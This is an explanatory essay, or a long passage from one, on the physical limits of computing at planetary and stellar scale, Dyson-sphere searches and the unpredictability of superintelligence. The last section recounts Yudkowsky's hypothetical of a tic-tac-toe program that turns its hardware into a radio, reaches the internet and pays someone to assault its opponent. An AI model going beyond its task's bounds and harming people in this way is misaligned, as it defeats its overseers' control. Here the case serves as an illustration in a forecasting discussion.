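- **Production in space, about 9 more.** Collectors capture a billion times as much solar energy as Earth could.

The total is 32 orders of magnitude. Software alone would give 12, and all three kinds of progress would give 23 without leaving Earth.

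The chip figure is based on thermodynamics and the production figures on the amount of sunlight, but the software figure is much weaker because it depends on a forecast of one model's training compute and on the assumption that an operation in that model is about as useful as one in a brain. If GPT-6 needed only 10^27 FLOP, the total would fall from 12 orders of magnitude to 10. The production figures are conservative. Forethought has 14 orders of magnitude between today's AI and the whole Sun, compared with nearly 17 in the table above, partly because Forethought leaves most of the electricity to other users and rounds down.

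### From operations to minds

Nobody has measured how much computing a brain does. If a lifetime of learning takes 10^24 FLOP over about 30 years (10^9 seconds), a brain runs at about 10^15 FLOP/s. Shulman likewise compares a brain to one H100, an Nvidia chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars.

A brain has roughly 10^14 connections between its neurons. If each carries between 0.1 and 10 signals a second, and imitating one signal takes between 1 and 100 FLOP, imitating them all takes between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. Copying the electrical behaviour of every neuron in detail could take more, perhaps 10^18 FLOP/s.

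Shulman avoids this problem by basing the estimate on energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so a million watts per person could support 50,000 brain-equivalents for each person. This assumes computers will match the brain's energy efficiency. If a brain does 10^15 FLOP/s, computers would need to be about five times as efficient as today's best chips.

A brain-equivalent is a unit of computing power, much as horsepower is a unit of engine power, so the number of brain-equivalents in a machine can differ from the number of minds it runs. For example, a machine that does 10^21 FLOP/s has enough computing power for a million brain-equivalents. Its owner could run a million systems at human speed, or a thousand systems a thousand times faster, each doing a year's thinking in about nine hours. The owner could also use the whole machine to run one much larger system.

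These choices suit different work. A million copies can check a million possible drugs at once, but they help little with a proof in which each step depends on the one before. More speed helps with such a proof, until the delay in moving signals around the machine limits it. The gains from a larger system are the hardest to predict. Shulman gives the example of weather forecasting, where small errors grow so quickly that an economy a trillion times larger might add only a week or so to short-term forecasts.

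Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence that grow with compute, and most of them make counting minds harder:

- It can take in and put out information faster.
- It can think faster, or explore more possibilities in parallel.
- It can hold and memorise far more.
- It can move to different hardware, perhaps while running.
- Its owner can copy it exactly, memories included, and can pause and restart the copies.
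- Its copies can share what they learn directly.

It is unclear whether a million copies that pool their experience every few seconds are a million minds or one. If most of the copies are paused, counting stored minds could give a far larger number than counting only running ones.

Storage is unlikely to be the limit. Armstrong and Sandberg allow 100 terabytes for the connections in one brain, and calculate that a gram of diamond could hold 5 × 10^22 bits if two kinds of carbon atom stood for 0 and 1. Storing 10^31 separate brains at that density would take about 1.6 × 10^20 kilograms, or one two-thousandth of Mercury's mass.

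Better software could also increase the number of minds, since a human-level system might need much less than 10^15 FLOP/s. Forethought's 12 orders of magnitude concern training, and a system that can be trained with a trillionth of the computation may still need as much as before to run. On running costs, Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms cut the cost of computing for a fixed AI task by at least a factor of four each year. If that continued, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost less than $1,000 in ten years, but nobody knows how far the cost could fall.

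Writers on the far future call everything a civilisation could eventually reach its cosmic endowment. If all the reachable stars powered computers near Landauer's limit for five billion years, the computers would perform about 10^83 FLOP. That is enough for 10^59 human lifetimes of learning, at 10^24 FLOP each. This is closer to an upper bound for ordinary computing than a forecast, because the furthest probes would spend billions of years travelling and most of the reachable galaxies could never exchange messages.

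### How quickly industry could grow on Earth

None of these limits shows how long the building would take. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, assumes that AI can do any work people do at a competitive cost. He uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate how fast output could grow if robots did all the work and the economy reinvested everything it made.

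An automated economy would double about once a year with the production methods of 2017, or closer to once every two years if it gave up fossil fuels. Growth today is much slower, mainly because new factories need workers, who can't be manufactured, and partly because people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces. An automated economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months.

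This growth would start slowly, because there are few robots and few machines for making them. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double, and two more to double again. Going from the 10^13 watts people use now to 10^16 takes ten doublings, which would take 10 to 20 years after the slow start if each took one to two years. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* also predicts that this growth will begin after the intelligence explosion and be slower, partly because robots are improving more slowly than AI.

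A companion essay by Binder, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, examines how much new designs could speed up industrial growth. Solar panels now take about a year to produce the energy used to make them, largely because manufacturers build them to last for decades. That durability is wasteful in an economy that doubles every few months. Binder designs a thin plastic solar film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre and lasts one year. Together with batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, it takes 0.9 million joules to build for each watt it delivers, so it pays back that energy in 0.9 million seconds, or about ten days.

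Factories and delays add to this. Binder calculates that the shortest doubling time would be about 16 days for this design, and between ten days and a month across all the designs he considers. Even with today's factories it would be about a month, and at that rate ten doublings would take less than a year.

This is a limit on how fast energy supply could grow, and other industries could grow more slowly. Chips and robots have long supply chains, which Binder says are harder to analyse from first principles. In one version of his model, making energy free shortens the doubling time of the whole economy only from about seven months to five and a half, because machine tools and steel then limit growth. Materials would also run short. The solar panels he describes would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium at about 10^14 watts, although seawater contains more iodine and other designs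 could do without caesium. Covering all the land on Earth with panels would yield 6 × 10^15 watts, so reaching Shulman's 10^16 would take more efficient panels or panels at sea.

The other doubt is whether people would allow it. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), objects that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments on both sides, concludes that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace most human labour, but that high confidence is unwarranted because regulation and physical bottlenecks could slow it.

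Binder replies that some country would allow such growth, and its neighbours would then have to follow or fall behind. This shows why a ban would be hard to maintain, but growth could still fall well short of the maximum, which requires a society to put almost everything it makes into more machines. His estimates are best read as upper limits on how fast growth could be.

### Taking Mercury apart

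A Dyson swarm would need far more material than anyone could launch from Earth. Armstrong and Sandberg propose getting it from Mercury, which is close to the Sun and rich in metal. Machines there would launch material into orbit and turn it into solar collectors, which would beam energy back to Mercury to launch more material. The proposal is an example of exploratory engineering, which uses known physics to work out what a technology could do before anyone can build it.

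They make five assumptions:

1. A third of the solar energy that falls on the collectors becomes usable power.
2. The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
3. A tenth of the power goes into launching material.
4. Turning the material into working collectors takes five years.
5. Half of Mercury's mass is suitable.

With these assumptions, the machines finish taking Mercury apart after 31 years and 85 days. Roughly, sunlight at Mercury delivers about 9,200 watts per square metre, so the first square kilometre of collectors gives 3 × 10^9 watts of usable power, and 3 × 10^8 watts of that go into launches. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 million joules, so the machines launch 34 kilograms a second, or 5.4 billion kilograms in five years. Half of that material makes about 680 square kilometres of collectors, at 3.9 kilograms per square metre.

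The area therefore grows about 680-fold in five years. A full swarm needs 4 × 10^16 square kilometres, which takes just under six rounds, or about 30 years. If launching were only a tenth as efficient, each round would multiply the area by 68 and the project would take about 45 years. If processing took one year instead of five, the project would take about eight years. The total time depends much more on how fast the machines can copy themselves than on how much energy they waste.

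The calculation leaves out heat. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post, points out that most of the work happens at the end, when the swarm would be beaming a large part of the Sun's output at Mercury. If all of the Sun's output turned into heat there, the planet's surface would reach about 97,000 kelvin, while the most heat-resistant material melts at around 4,000 kelvin.

Mercury's surface can radiate only so much power at a given temperature, which limits how fast the planet could be taken apart. Taking it apart completely requires 1.8 × 10^30 joules. If launching the material produced as much heat as the energy used to lift it, the job would take about 50 years with the surface at 4,000 kelvin, 850 years at 2,000 kelvin (where rock melts), and 14,000 years at 1,000 kelvin.

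This is a good objection to the 31-year estimate, but a swarm may not need half of Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors are as heavy as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick, but the two note that a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick on light supports would probably do. The film alone would take about 0.1% of Mercury's mass, and removing that much from the surface takes about one six-hundredth of the energy. At 2,000 kelvin, the 850 years would shrink to about 17 months, plus the time for the supports and the early rounds of growth. The blog post also suggests using asteroids, which lose heat more easily because they are spread out. A light swarm might therefore still be built in a few decades, if machines can run mines and factories on Mercury without people.

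### Data centres in orbit

Companies have started to move in this direction on a very small scale. In January 2026 SpaceX, the rocket company run by Elon Musk, applied to put up to one million data centre satellites into orbit at heights of 500 to 2,000 kilometres. *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a public notice from the FCC, the US satellite regulator, quotes the company as calling this the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", one that can use all the energy of its star. SpaceX has also bought Musk's AI company, xAI. Scientific American quotes a memo signed by Musk about the immense power and cooling that data centres on the ground require.

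The FCC approved the plan on 25 November 2026. Mathur writes in *Data centres in space?* that SpaceX must launch the first satellites by November 2033, 100,000 by November 2035 and half a million by November 2038. Its present network has just over 11,000 satellites. Amazon, which operates a rival network, suggested that launching the full million could take centuries.

Musk has promised a first launch for SpaceX's system in late 2027. Other companies have similar plans. The Straits Times' *US clears SpaceX to launch up to one million orbital data centre satellites* reports that the start-up Starcloud ran an advanced processor on a satellite in late 2025, and that Google, whose project is called Suncatcher, did the same in October 2026. A satellite in a suitable orbit gets continuous sunlight and can collect solar energy about eight times as efficiently as on the ground. The companies still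 have to deal with radiation, extreme temperatures and debris.

If each of SpaceX's million satellites used 100 kilowatts, together they would use 10^11 watts. This is ten times the starting figure for AI above, but matching the Sun's power output would take about 4 × 10^15 networks of this size. The plans are evidence that companies will pay to get around limits on Earth, but they are almost no evidence of how soon anyone could build a swarm.

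### Which inputs matter most

Estimates vary much more for some inputs than for others. The table shows how many orders of magnitude each input could add to the number of brain-equivalents.

| Input | Low case | High case | Difference in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, within the solar system | 5% of Earth's sunlight | The whole Sun | 10.6 |
| Energy, beyond it | The Sun | All reachable stars | 20 |
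| Chip efficiency | Today's | Near Landauer's limit | 6.5 |
| Computing power of a brain | 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^13 FLOP/s | 4 |
| Speed of probes | 50% of light speed | 99% of light speed | 1.6 |
| Share of sunlight that becomes usable power | A third | All of it | 0.5 |

Without counting other stars, the low cases together give 10^12 brain-equivalents and the high cases give 10^33. The low figure is more than a hundred times the number of people alive. Software improvements could raise these numbers further, but nobody can estimate well by how much.

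Perfect knowledge of the brain would remove only four of the 21 orders of magnitude between the two figures. Half of the 21 depend on whether anyone builds far beyond Earth. Physics allows either outcome, so narrowing the range much further requires asking who would want that much computing power, and what for.

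## Working out how a planet-sized or star-sized computer would have to be built

Anyone who builds a very large computer has to fit its parts into some space, supply them with energy, remove their heat and pass signals between them. Packing the parts closely shortens signal delays but makes heat harder to remove, and spreading them out has the opposite effect. Because every builder faces this trade-off, a forecaster can work out part of the design without knowing the computer's purpose.

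### Density, speed, heat and weight

In *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, Sandberg (1999) worked through these limits for machines made of ordinary matter and for some much stranger ones. Storage is the easiest requirement to meet. At about ten atoms per bit, a cubic centimetre could hold 5 × 10^21 bits.

High speeds are harder to achieve. Parts made of molecules can't switch more than about 10^15 times a second, because faster switching would involve enough energy to break chemical bonds. Most designs would overheat at much lower speeds. A machine that stored only 10^12 bits in each cubic centimetre and erased them all 10^15 times a second at room temperature would give off 2.8 million watts per cubic centimetre and vaporise, even if each erasure used only the minimum energy set by Landauer's limit.

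Large machines have more trouble with heat than small ones, because they produce it throughout their volume but can radiate it only from their surface. For a solid ball, the largest possible radius is

r = 3σT⁴ / P

where T is the highest temperature the parts can stand, P is the heat produced in watts per cubic metre, and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10^(−8). At 1,000 kelvin, a ball that produces one watt per cubic metre can have a radius of at most 170 kilometres. A human body produces roughly 1,000 watts per cubic metre, and at that rate the limit is 170 metres. Pumping a coolant out to large radiators would help, at the cost of extra machinery and energy.

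Weight also limits the computer's size. A solid diamond ball with a radius of more than about 9,800 kilometres, one and a half times Earth's, would crush the crystal at its centre.

### Zeus, a planet made mostly of cables

Enthusiasts in the 1990s called a planet-sized computer a Jupiter brain. Sandberg's version, Zeus, is a nearly solid sphere of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times Earth's mass. A shield protects it from cosmic rays, and fusion reactors outside the shield supply its power.

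The planet-sized computer's basic unit is a node 0.3 millimetres across, which is how far light travels in a trillionth of a second, the time one switching step takes. Each node is linked to about 100 others, nearly all of them close by, but on average one is somewhere else on the planet.

That one remote link determines the layout of the whole machine. It is a ten-thousandth of a millimetre wide and averages 12,000 kilometres long, so its volume is 1.2 × 10^(−7) cubic metres, or 6 × 10^(−8) for each of the two nodes it connects. A node takes up 2.7 × 10^(−11) cubic metres, so the cables need about 2,200 times as much room as the nodes. Sandberg puts the nodes in a layer 1,350 metres thick at the surface, where they can shed their heat, and fills the interior with cables. A larger planet would use its space even less efficiently. Doubling the radius would give eight times the volume but only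 four times as many nodes, because each remote link would be twice as long.

The surface layer has room for about 5 × 10^28 nodes. (Sandberg's own count, 5 × 10^37, must be a slip, since that many nodes would fill the sphere more than 400,000 times over.)

Zeus runs at 4 kelvin, about one degree above the background temperature of space. At that temperature it can radiate only 10^10 watts, which is about the upper estimate for the power used by all the world's AI systems in early 2025. That is enough power to erase 2.6 × 10^32 bits a second, or about 5,000 per node, while each node can take a trillion steps a second. Only one step in 200 million can therefore erase a bit, so the design works only if reversible computing does. Sending signals also uses energy. If each bit sent used the minimum energy at 4 kelvin and the machine recovered none of it, the average link could carry only about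 70 bits a second.

If the Zeus sphere were warmed to room temperature, it could erase about 600,000 times as many bits per second, but it would need 46 million times the power.

### How long signals take

Sandberg measures how spread out a machine is by dividing the time a signal takes to cross it by the time one basic step takes. In a human brain, a signal moving at 100 metres a second covers 10 centimetres in a millisecond, which is about as long as a neuron takes to fire, so the ratio is about 1, compared with about 40 billion for Zeus.

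The delays are easier to picture as waiting times. A mind that runs a million times faster than a human mind does a year of thinking in 32 seconds. The table shows how long a one-way signal at the speed of light would seem to take to such a mind.

| Distance | Delay | Delay as the fast mind experiences it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 metres | 0.1 microseconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Across Zeus (18,000 km) | 0.06 seconds | 17 hours |
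| Across Jupiter (140,000 km) | 0.47 seconds | 5 days |
| Across a shell at Mercury's distance from the Sun (116 million km) | 6.4 minutes | 12 years |
| Across the galaxy (100,000 light-years) | 100,000 years | 100 billion years |

A question and its answer take twice as long as a one-way message, so a fast mind on the Mercury shell that sent a question to the far side would wait 24 subjective years for a reply.

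### One mind or many

The human mind acts as a whole over a few tenths of a second. Light travels 30,000 kilometres in a tenth of a second, and Sandberg takes that distance as the maximum size for a human-like mind that thinks at human speed. Zeus is smaller than that, so it could be a single mind if it thought no faster than we do. At a million times human speed, the maximum size would be 30 metres.

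A larger mind could stay unified by slowing down. A shell at Mercury's distance from the Sun would have to think roughly 4,000 times more slowly than a human for the whole shell to take part in each thought, so one subjective day would take more than ten years. A galaxy-sized mind would need a million years for one subjective second. But a 30-metre piece of the shell could think four billion times as fast as the whole, so the pieces would do nearly all the thinking.

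Sandberg suggests a way round this. People react quickly although their brains as a whole are slow, because fast local systems handle most tasks and slower ones step in only when necessary. Yet people experience themselves as a single mind. A very large mind could have many more such levels, with the highest ones setting general policy over years while the lower ones did everything else.

Such a computer might feel like one mind from the inside, but its parts would have to make most decisions without consulting each other. A region that waits 24 years for an answer needs its own memories and judgement, and some authority to act. Identical copies could keep making the same decisions without exchanging messages, but only while they faced the same circumstances. So a machine the size of a planet or larger that runs much faster than a human has to be organised like a society.

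### Jupiter brains and Matrioshka brains

Robert Bradbury argued in *M-Brains trump J-Brains* (1999), a post to a mailing list, that planets are the wrong shape for computers because a body the size of Jupiter can't use all of a star's power without melting. To radiate the Sun's whole output, Jupiter's surface would have to reach about 18,000 kelvin, three times as hot as the Sun's. Bradbury added that a solid planet would waste most of its energy pumping coolant through itself.

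These objections rule out a Jupiter brain that runs on a star's full power. They matter less for Zeus, which uses very little power and keeps its nodes at the surface. But a machine like Zeus leaves almost all of the star's energy unused.

Bradbury's alternative is the Matrioshka brain, named after Russian nesting dolls. It consists of several shells of computers around a star. The innermost shell runs on starlight, and each of the others runs on waste heat from the shell inside it, using materials suited to its temperature. Bradbury estimated that this design could use 80% to 90% of the star's energy, compared with about 30% for a single shell. The brain would have at least 10^15 times the thinking capacity of humanity.

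Bradbury also considered filling the shells with small Jupiter brains, but each would heat its neighbours, and the added shielding and cooling would eventually outweigh the benefit of shorter signal paths. He conceded that a Jupiter brain might solve some problems fastest. The two designs could also work together. Sandberg describes a swarm of computers at Earth's distance from the Sun that could erase about 30 trillion times as many bits per second as Zeus. He suggests keeping machines like Zeus in orbit outside the swarm as archives.

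Later work on thermodynamics undermines the case for nesting. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, calculates how much computing a shell could do at best. Starlight carries little entropy for its energy because it comes from a hot surface, and the same energy leaves as cooler waste heat that carries much more. The difference is all the entropy the computers are allowed to produce, and every erased bit uses up a fixed amount. The greatest number of erasures per second is

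(4/3) × L / (kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T*)

where L is the star's power output, T* is the temperature of its surface, and T is the temperature of the surface that radiates into space. The factor of 4/3 comes from the way radiation carries entropy.

Extra shells inside the outermost one would share the same energy supply, not add to it, and Wright concludes that nesting brings little or no advantage. With nearly ideal equipment, a single shell at Earth's distance from the Sun could turn 93% of the sunlight into useful work, far above Bradbury's 30%. If engineers never got much past 30%, a second shell might still be worth building to capture some of the energy the first one wasted.

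Applied to the Sun, the formula also shows how little the builders would gain from a larger shell of the same thickness:

| Distance from the Sun | Temperature (kelvin) | Erasures per second | Material (Earth's distance = 1) | Delay across |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury's | 630 | 7.5 × 10^46 | 0.15 | 6.4 minutes |
| Earth's | 390 | 1.3 × 10^47 | 1 | 17 minutes |
| Ten times Earth's | 125 | 4.2 × 10^47 | 100 | 2.8 hours |

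Moving a shell of computers from Earth's distance from the Sun to ten times as far out takes 100 times the material for little more than three times the computing. An earlier review by Wright, *Dyson Spheres* (2020), found that computers benefit more than other machines from a large, cold shell, because they both get more useful work out of the starlight and need less energy for each operation. The returns still diminish strongly. Sandberg calculated in 1999 that if material and delay did not matter, the best shell would be about 4,500 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, at 6 kelvin, but he dismissed it as impractical.

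Wright finds that a small, hot shell is generally the best use of a limited mass. A smaller shell also reduces signal delay. A builder who was short of material or time would therefore put the computers close to the star, at about the highest temperature they could survive.

### Black holes

The most extreme way to shorten signal paths is to compress the computer into a black hole. Following the physicist Seth Lloyd, Sandberg describes a one-kilogram black hole that would perform about 10^31 operations on 10^16 bits and evaporate after 10^(−19) seconds, releasing as much energy as a 20-megaton bomb. Flipping a bit would take about as long as sending a signal from one side to the other, so no part would have to wait for distant parts. The scheme works only if the radiation carries the results out. It also requires a way to load the problem and read the answer, and nobody knows how to do either.

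Large black holes might be more useful for cooling. One with the Sun's mass is colder than a millionth of a kelvin, which is far colder than the sky. A computer could dump its heat into the black hole as long as nothing else fell in.

### Whether to compute now or wait

Space is getting colder as the universe expands, so erasing a bit will take less energy in the future. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, argue that a civilisation that wants as much computing as possible should therefore gather resources now and use them later. They call this aestivation, after animals that sleep through hot summers, and propose it as a reason nobody has seen aliens.

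The background temperature is now about 3 kelvin. In about 1.4 trillion years it will level off near 3 × 10^(−30) kelvin, so each joule could then power 10^30 times as many bit erasures. At that rate, converting Earth's mass to energy would power more computing than the whole observable universe could power today.

In practice the gain would be much smaller, because a working computer warms itself. A computer the size of a supercluster of galaxies, running on one watt, would settle at about 3 × 10^(−11) kelvin. Near the final temperature of the universe, it would take 10^17 years to radiate away the heat from one erasure. Sandberg and colleagues regard a machine at 10^(−8) kelvin as more realistic. That reduces the wait to about 270 billion years and the gain to a factor of about 300 million. A gain that large would still be worth waiting for if the argument were right.

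The hypothesis needs several more assumptions to explain why we see no signs of other civilisations. Some civilisations must have matured long before ours, spread widely, solved their internal disputes and become able to defend what they hold. At least some of them must choose to wait, and their waiting must be hard to detect.

A more basic problem with the physics is that a computer doesn't have to send its entropy into the sky, as Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) point out in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*. For example, heat flowing from a tank of hot water to a tank of cold water can drive an engine that powers a machine for erasing bits, and the waste heat can go into the cold tank. This continues until the tanks reach the same temperature. The number of bits erased depends only on how far from equilibrium the tanks were at the start, not on the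 temperature of the sky.

The universe is full of temperature differences, such as those between hot stars and cold planets. A civilisation can use them at any time without reducing how much it can compute later, as long as it keeps the waste heat in matter it controls. Waiting helps only after it controls all the matter it can reach and has brought that matter to one temperature.

The rebuttal is convincing and removes the reason for being idle now. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out some features of an expanding universe, so the very distant future remains uncertain. But both sides' views imply that a civilisation that wanted the most computing would start by taking control of as much matter as possible. Sandberg and colleagues expect it to expand early and then sleep, while Bennett and colleagues see even more reason for it to expand and none for it to sleep.

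### Searching for waste heat

A computer powered by a whole star would give off heat whatever it was computing, so astronomers can look for one without guessing its purpose. They use the term "Dyson sphere" for a structure that surrounds a star to collect its energy, whether it is a solid shell or a swarm of separate objects. A star inside one would look dimmer than usual in visible light and unusually bright in the infrared.

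In *Project Hephaistos* (2024), Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues searched about five million stars within 1,000 light-years and found seven candidate Dyson spheres. All seven stars were red dwarfs with an infrared glow that would fit a partial sphere capturing roughly 7% to 17% of the star's light. A separate search by Contardo and Hogg found 54 candidates, according to *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025).

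Follow-up work has weakened the case for the Hephaistos candidates. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, added three similar stars and found that all ten seemed to be ordinary mature red dwarfs. Dust left over from a star's youth was therefore an unlikely source of the infrared glow, which remained unexplained. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, then observed candidates D and E with the James Webb Space Telescope and found that each has a dusty galaxy far behind it, about one arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree) away in the sky. The infrared satellite used in the original search had blurred star and galaxy together.

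Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) checked older images and radio surveys in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*. They found strong evidence of background objects near candidates B and C, and had already traced the glow of G to a distant galaxy. The evidence is suggestive for A and marginal for F, H and J. They found no obvious contamination for candidate I, but the same check had found nothing suspicious about D, where Webb then found a galaxy. Korn and colleagues now consider background galaxies the leading explanation for all ten candidates, and further observations are under way.

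The original search had underestimated this risk. Suazo and colleagues calculated that about 12 stars in a million would have a suitable galaxy close enough for its light to be mistaken for the star's. They applied this rate only to the 200,000 stars that the satellite had detected at the longer infrared wavelengths, which gives two or three false alarms. But some of those stars were detectable only because a galaxy behind them had added its light. Applying the rate to all five million stars gives about 60 false alarms. Zackrisson and colleagues consider this too high because other checks would have removed many of them, but a handful could still have survived.

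Other astronomers look for whole galaxies full of Dyson spheres. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, modelled the light of 129 nearby galaxies and found no sign of them. When they tested their method by adding artificial signals to the data, they could detect swarms that captured as little as 4% to 5% of the starlight in galaxies that form few new stars. They conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies have swarms that capture a quarter of their starlight. They also describe Brian Lacki's earlier search of about three million galaxies, which found none completely enclosed behind a very cold screen but did not rule out partial or warmer swarms.

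If every remaining candidate turned out to be a galaxy, astronomers could conclude that large, warm Dyson spheres are rare among nearby stars. But the five million stars searched are only about one in 60,000 of those in our galaxy, and the searches could also miss small swarms and cold machines. Zeus, for example, gives off less heat than many cities use and would be invisible from another star.

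An empty sky would be even weaker evidence of what our own successors might build. We would see no Dyson spheres if civilisations with superintelligent machines were common but none wanted one, or if every such civilisation enclosed its star but the nearest was too far away to see. A confirmed discovery would be much more informative because it would prove that someone had chosen to collect a star's worth of energy, though the heat would not reveal what the energy was for.

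### Unknown physics and unknown aims

These calculations depend on the physics behind them. The light-speed limit and the second law of thermodynamics are about as secure as anything in science, so the delays and the need to get rid of entropy are safe assumptions. Limits that depend on materials are less certain. Matter as dense as an atomic nucleus might hold 10^40 bits per cubic centimetre, but Sandberg notes that nobody knows whether it can form stable structures. If wormholes existed and someone could keep them open, they would connect distant places directly and let a mind span a galaxy without the delays. Even without new physics, good reversible computers would need so little energy that their owners might have little reason to enclose a star.

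A bigger gap is that we don't know what the builders would want. Sandberg wrote of these machines that "their exact uses cannot be predicted", since they would depend on the wishes of beings very unlike us. The uses also affect the design. A civilisation that wanted as many happy minds as possible could let every region run at its own pace, but one whose work required every part to agree before the next step would have to wait for its slowest message, which would take 326 million years across a supercluster.

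Physics can determine the best design only after someone has decided whether to save time or energy. Someone who wanted one hard proof soon would build a small, hot computer, while someone who wanted the most computation per joule, regardless of when it happened, would build a large, cold one.

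## What can be predicted about a mind more capable than the forecaster

Science fiction writers were among the first to struggle with predicting minds smarter than their own. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, reported that writers who extrapolated technology carefully had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years away, but now it seemed to begin within decades. Vinge had the same difficulty, and never wrote the sequel he considered important, about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he once tried a similar story, the editor John Campbell rejected it, saying that Vinge couldn't write such a story and neither could anyone else.

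Vinge called a mind "weakly superhuman" if it worked like a human one but much faster. A strongly superhuman mind would also think better, in ways he found hard to describe. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand dog years, would reach any human insight. He thought many forecasters were imagining only the weak kind.

Yet even Vinge thought people could predict some things about the strong kind. He expected such minds to exchange information far faster than speech allows, and to copy and merge parts of themselves. He also expected them to keep human-level systems for simpler work, some of it just signal processing.

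### Unpredictable moves, predictable results

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves. If they could have, they could have beaten Kasparov themselves by playing those moves. But they knew that it would try to win, and the better it became, the more confident they could be that it would succeed. Yudkowsky calls this combination Vingean uncertainty. *Vinge's Principle*, a page on Arbital, an online encyclopedia to which he contributed, uses the same chess example.

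Suppose a novice playing against Deep Blue tries to predict its moves, treating each of 20 legal moves as equally likely on every turn. The novice has about a 1 in 10^52 chance of predicting 40 moves in a row, but can still be almost certain of losing.

Suppose a second machine picks its moves at random, using exactly the probabilities the novice gave to Deep Blue's moves. The novice expects the same from both machines on any single turn, but over a whole game expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a fair chance against the random machine. A strange move by Deep Blue probably has a good reason behind it, while the same move by the random machine is probably a blunder.

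The novice is therefore confident about the result because they know how Deep Blue chooses its moves, information that their probabilities for each turn leave out. If a forecaster could follow every line of play to its end, their probabilities would include this information, but nobody can do that for chess.

### What Vinge's Principle rules out

According to Vinge's Principle, a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one when the domain is too complicated for perfect play.

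The principle concerns what a forecaster can do in a reasonable time without a machine's help. A reader of Arbital's page objected that a person could work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper. That is true in theory, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person who took a minute over each would need about 380 years to reproduce one second of its play.

An AI system that designs a more capable successor also has to approve it without knowing exactly what it will do. In an intelligence explosion, each generation would have this problem with the next, so people couldn't avoid it by asking today's systems what systems several generations ahead would plan in detail.

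Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a formal version as a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. So the person would be as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

At most, this proves that nobody can predict all the decisions. People might still predict most of them, or the ones that matter. The third step is also doubtful. Someone with a second copy of the program and a fast enough computer could predict the first copy's decisions by running the second, without becoming any smarter.

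Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance, and claims only that specific actions can't be predicted "precisely and consistently". His proof doesn't establish his further conclusion that 100% safe AI will always be impossible, because people can sometimes rule out a dangerous outcome without foreseeing every step.

### Why some domains are harder than others

An agent is cognitively uncontainable if we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, explains that whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the domain. A novice can't imagine everything a strong program might do on a chessboard, but knows that the program won't knock the board over.

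Tic-tac-toe is a very simple game, and players can fill its nine squares in at most 362,880 orders. Many people know how to play it perfectly, so a superintelligence could only draw against them. Hutter points out that in a world consisting only of tic-tac-toe, faster computers could never produce an intelligence explosion, because no player can improve on perfect play.

The real world contains every game and is far richer than any of them. Yudkowsky imagines a tic-tac-toe program that uses its transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. A forecaster who considered only moves on the board would not predict this.

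In the strong form of uncontainability, the agent knows facts that we don't, and we wouldn't recognise its plan as a good one even if we saw it. For example, someone in the 11th century would have understood how running river water over nearby surfaces could cool a house, but they wouldn't have recognised a drawing of an air conditioner as a way to do the same, because they didn't know the physics that makes it work.

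How well people know a domain therefore matters as much as its size. Chemists are confident that no ordinary chemical reaction can turn lead into gold, however smart the chemist. There is less reason for confidence about human psychology, because people have often found surprising ways to manipulate one another. Similarly, forecasters can be more confident about how heat and signal delay would limit a planet-sized computer than about what it might think of or talk people into.

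Predicting a win also requires a domain that rewards skill. A superintelligence would have no advantage over a child in a game decided by tossing a fair coin. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala (2016) considers the argument that the world is as hard to forecast as the weather, so extra intelligence soon stops helping. He agrees that such limits exist but sees no reason to think people are close to them. In one forecasting tournament, the best participants, who had no special expertise on most of the questions, were more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead.

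### Unknown goals

Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had chosen it. Nobody knows the goals of whoever will control a star's worth of computing power, and the chess example is much less encouraging without that knowledge. A forecaster has to consider every goal the owner might have:

P(outcome) = the sum, over all possible goals, of P(goal) × P(outcome, given that goal)

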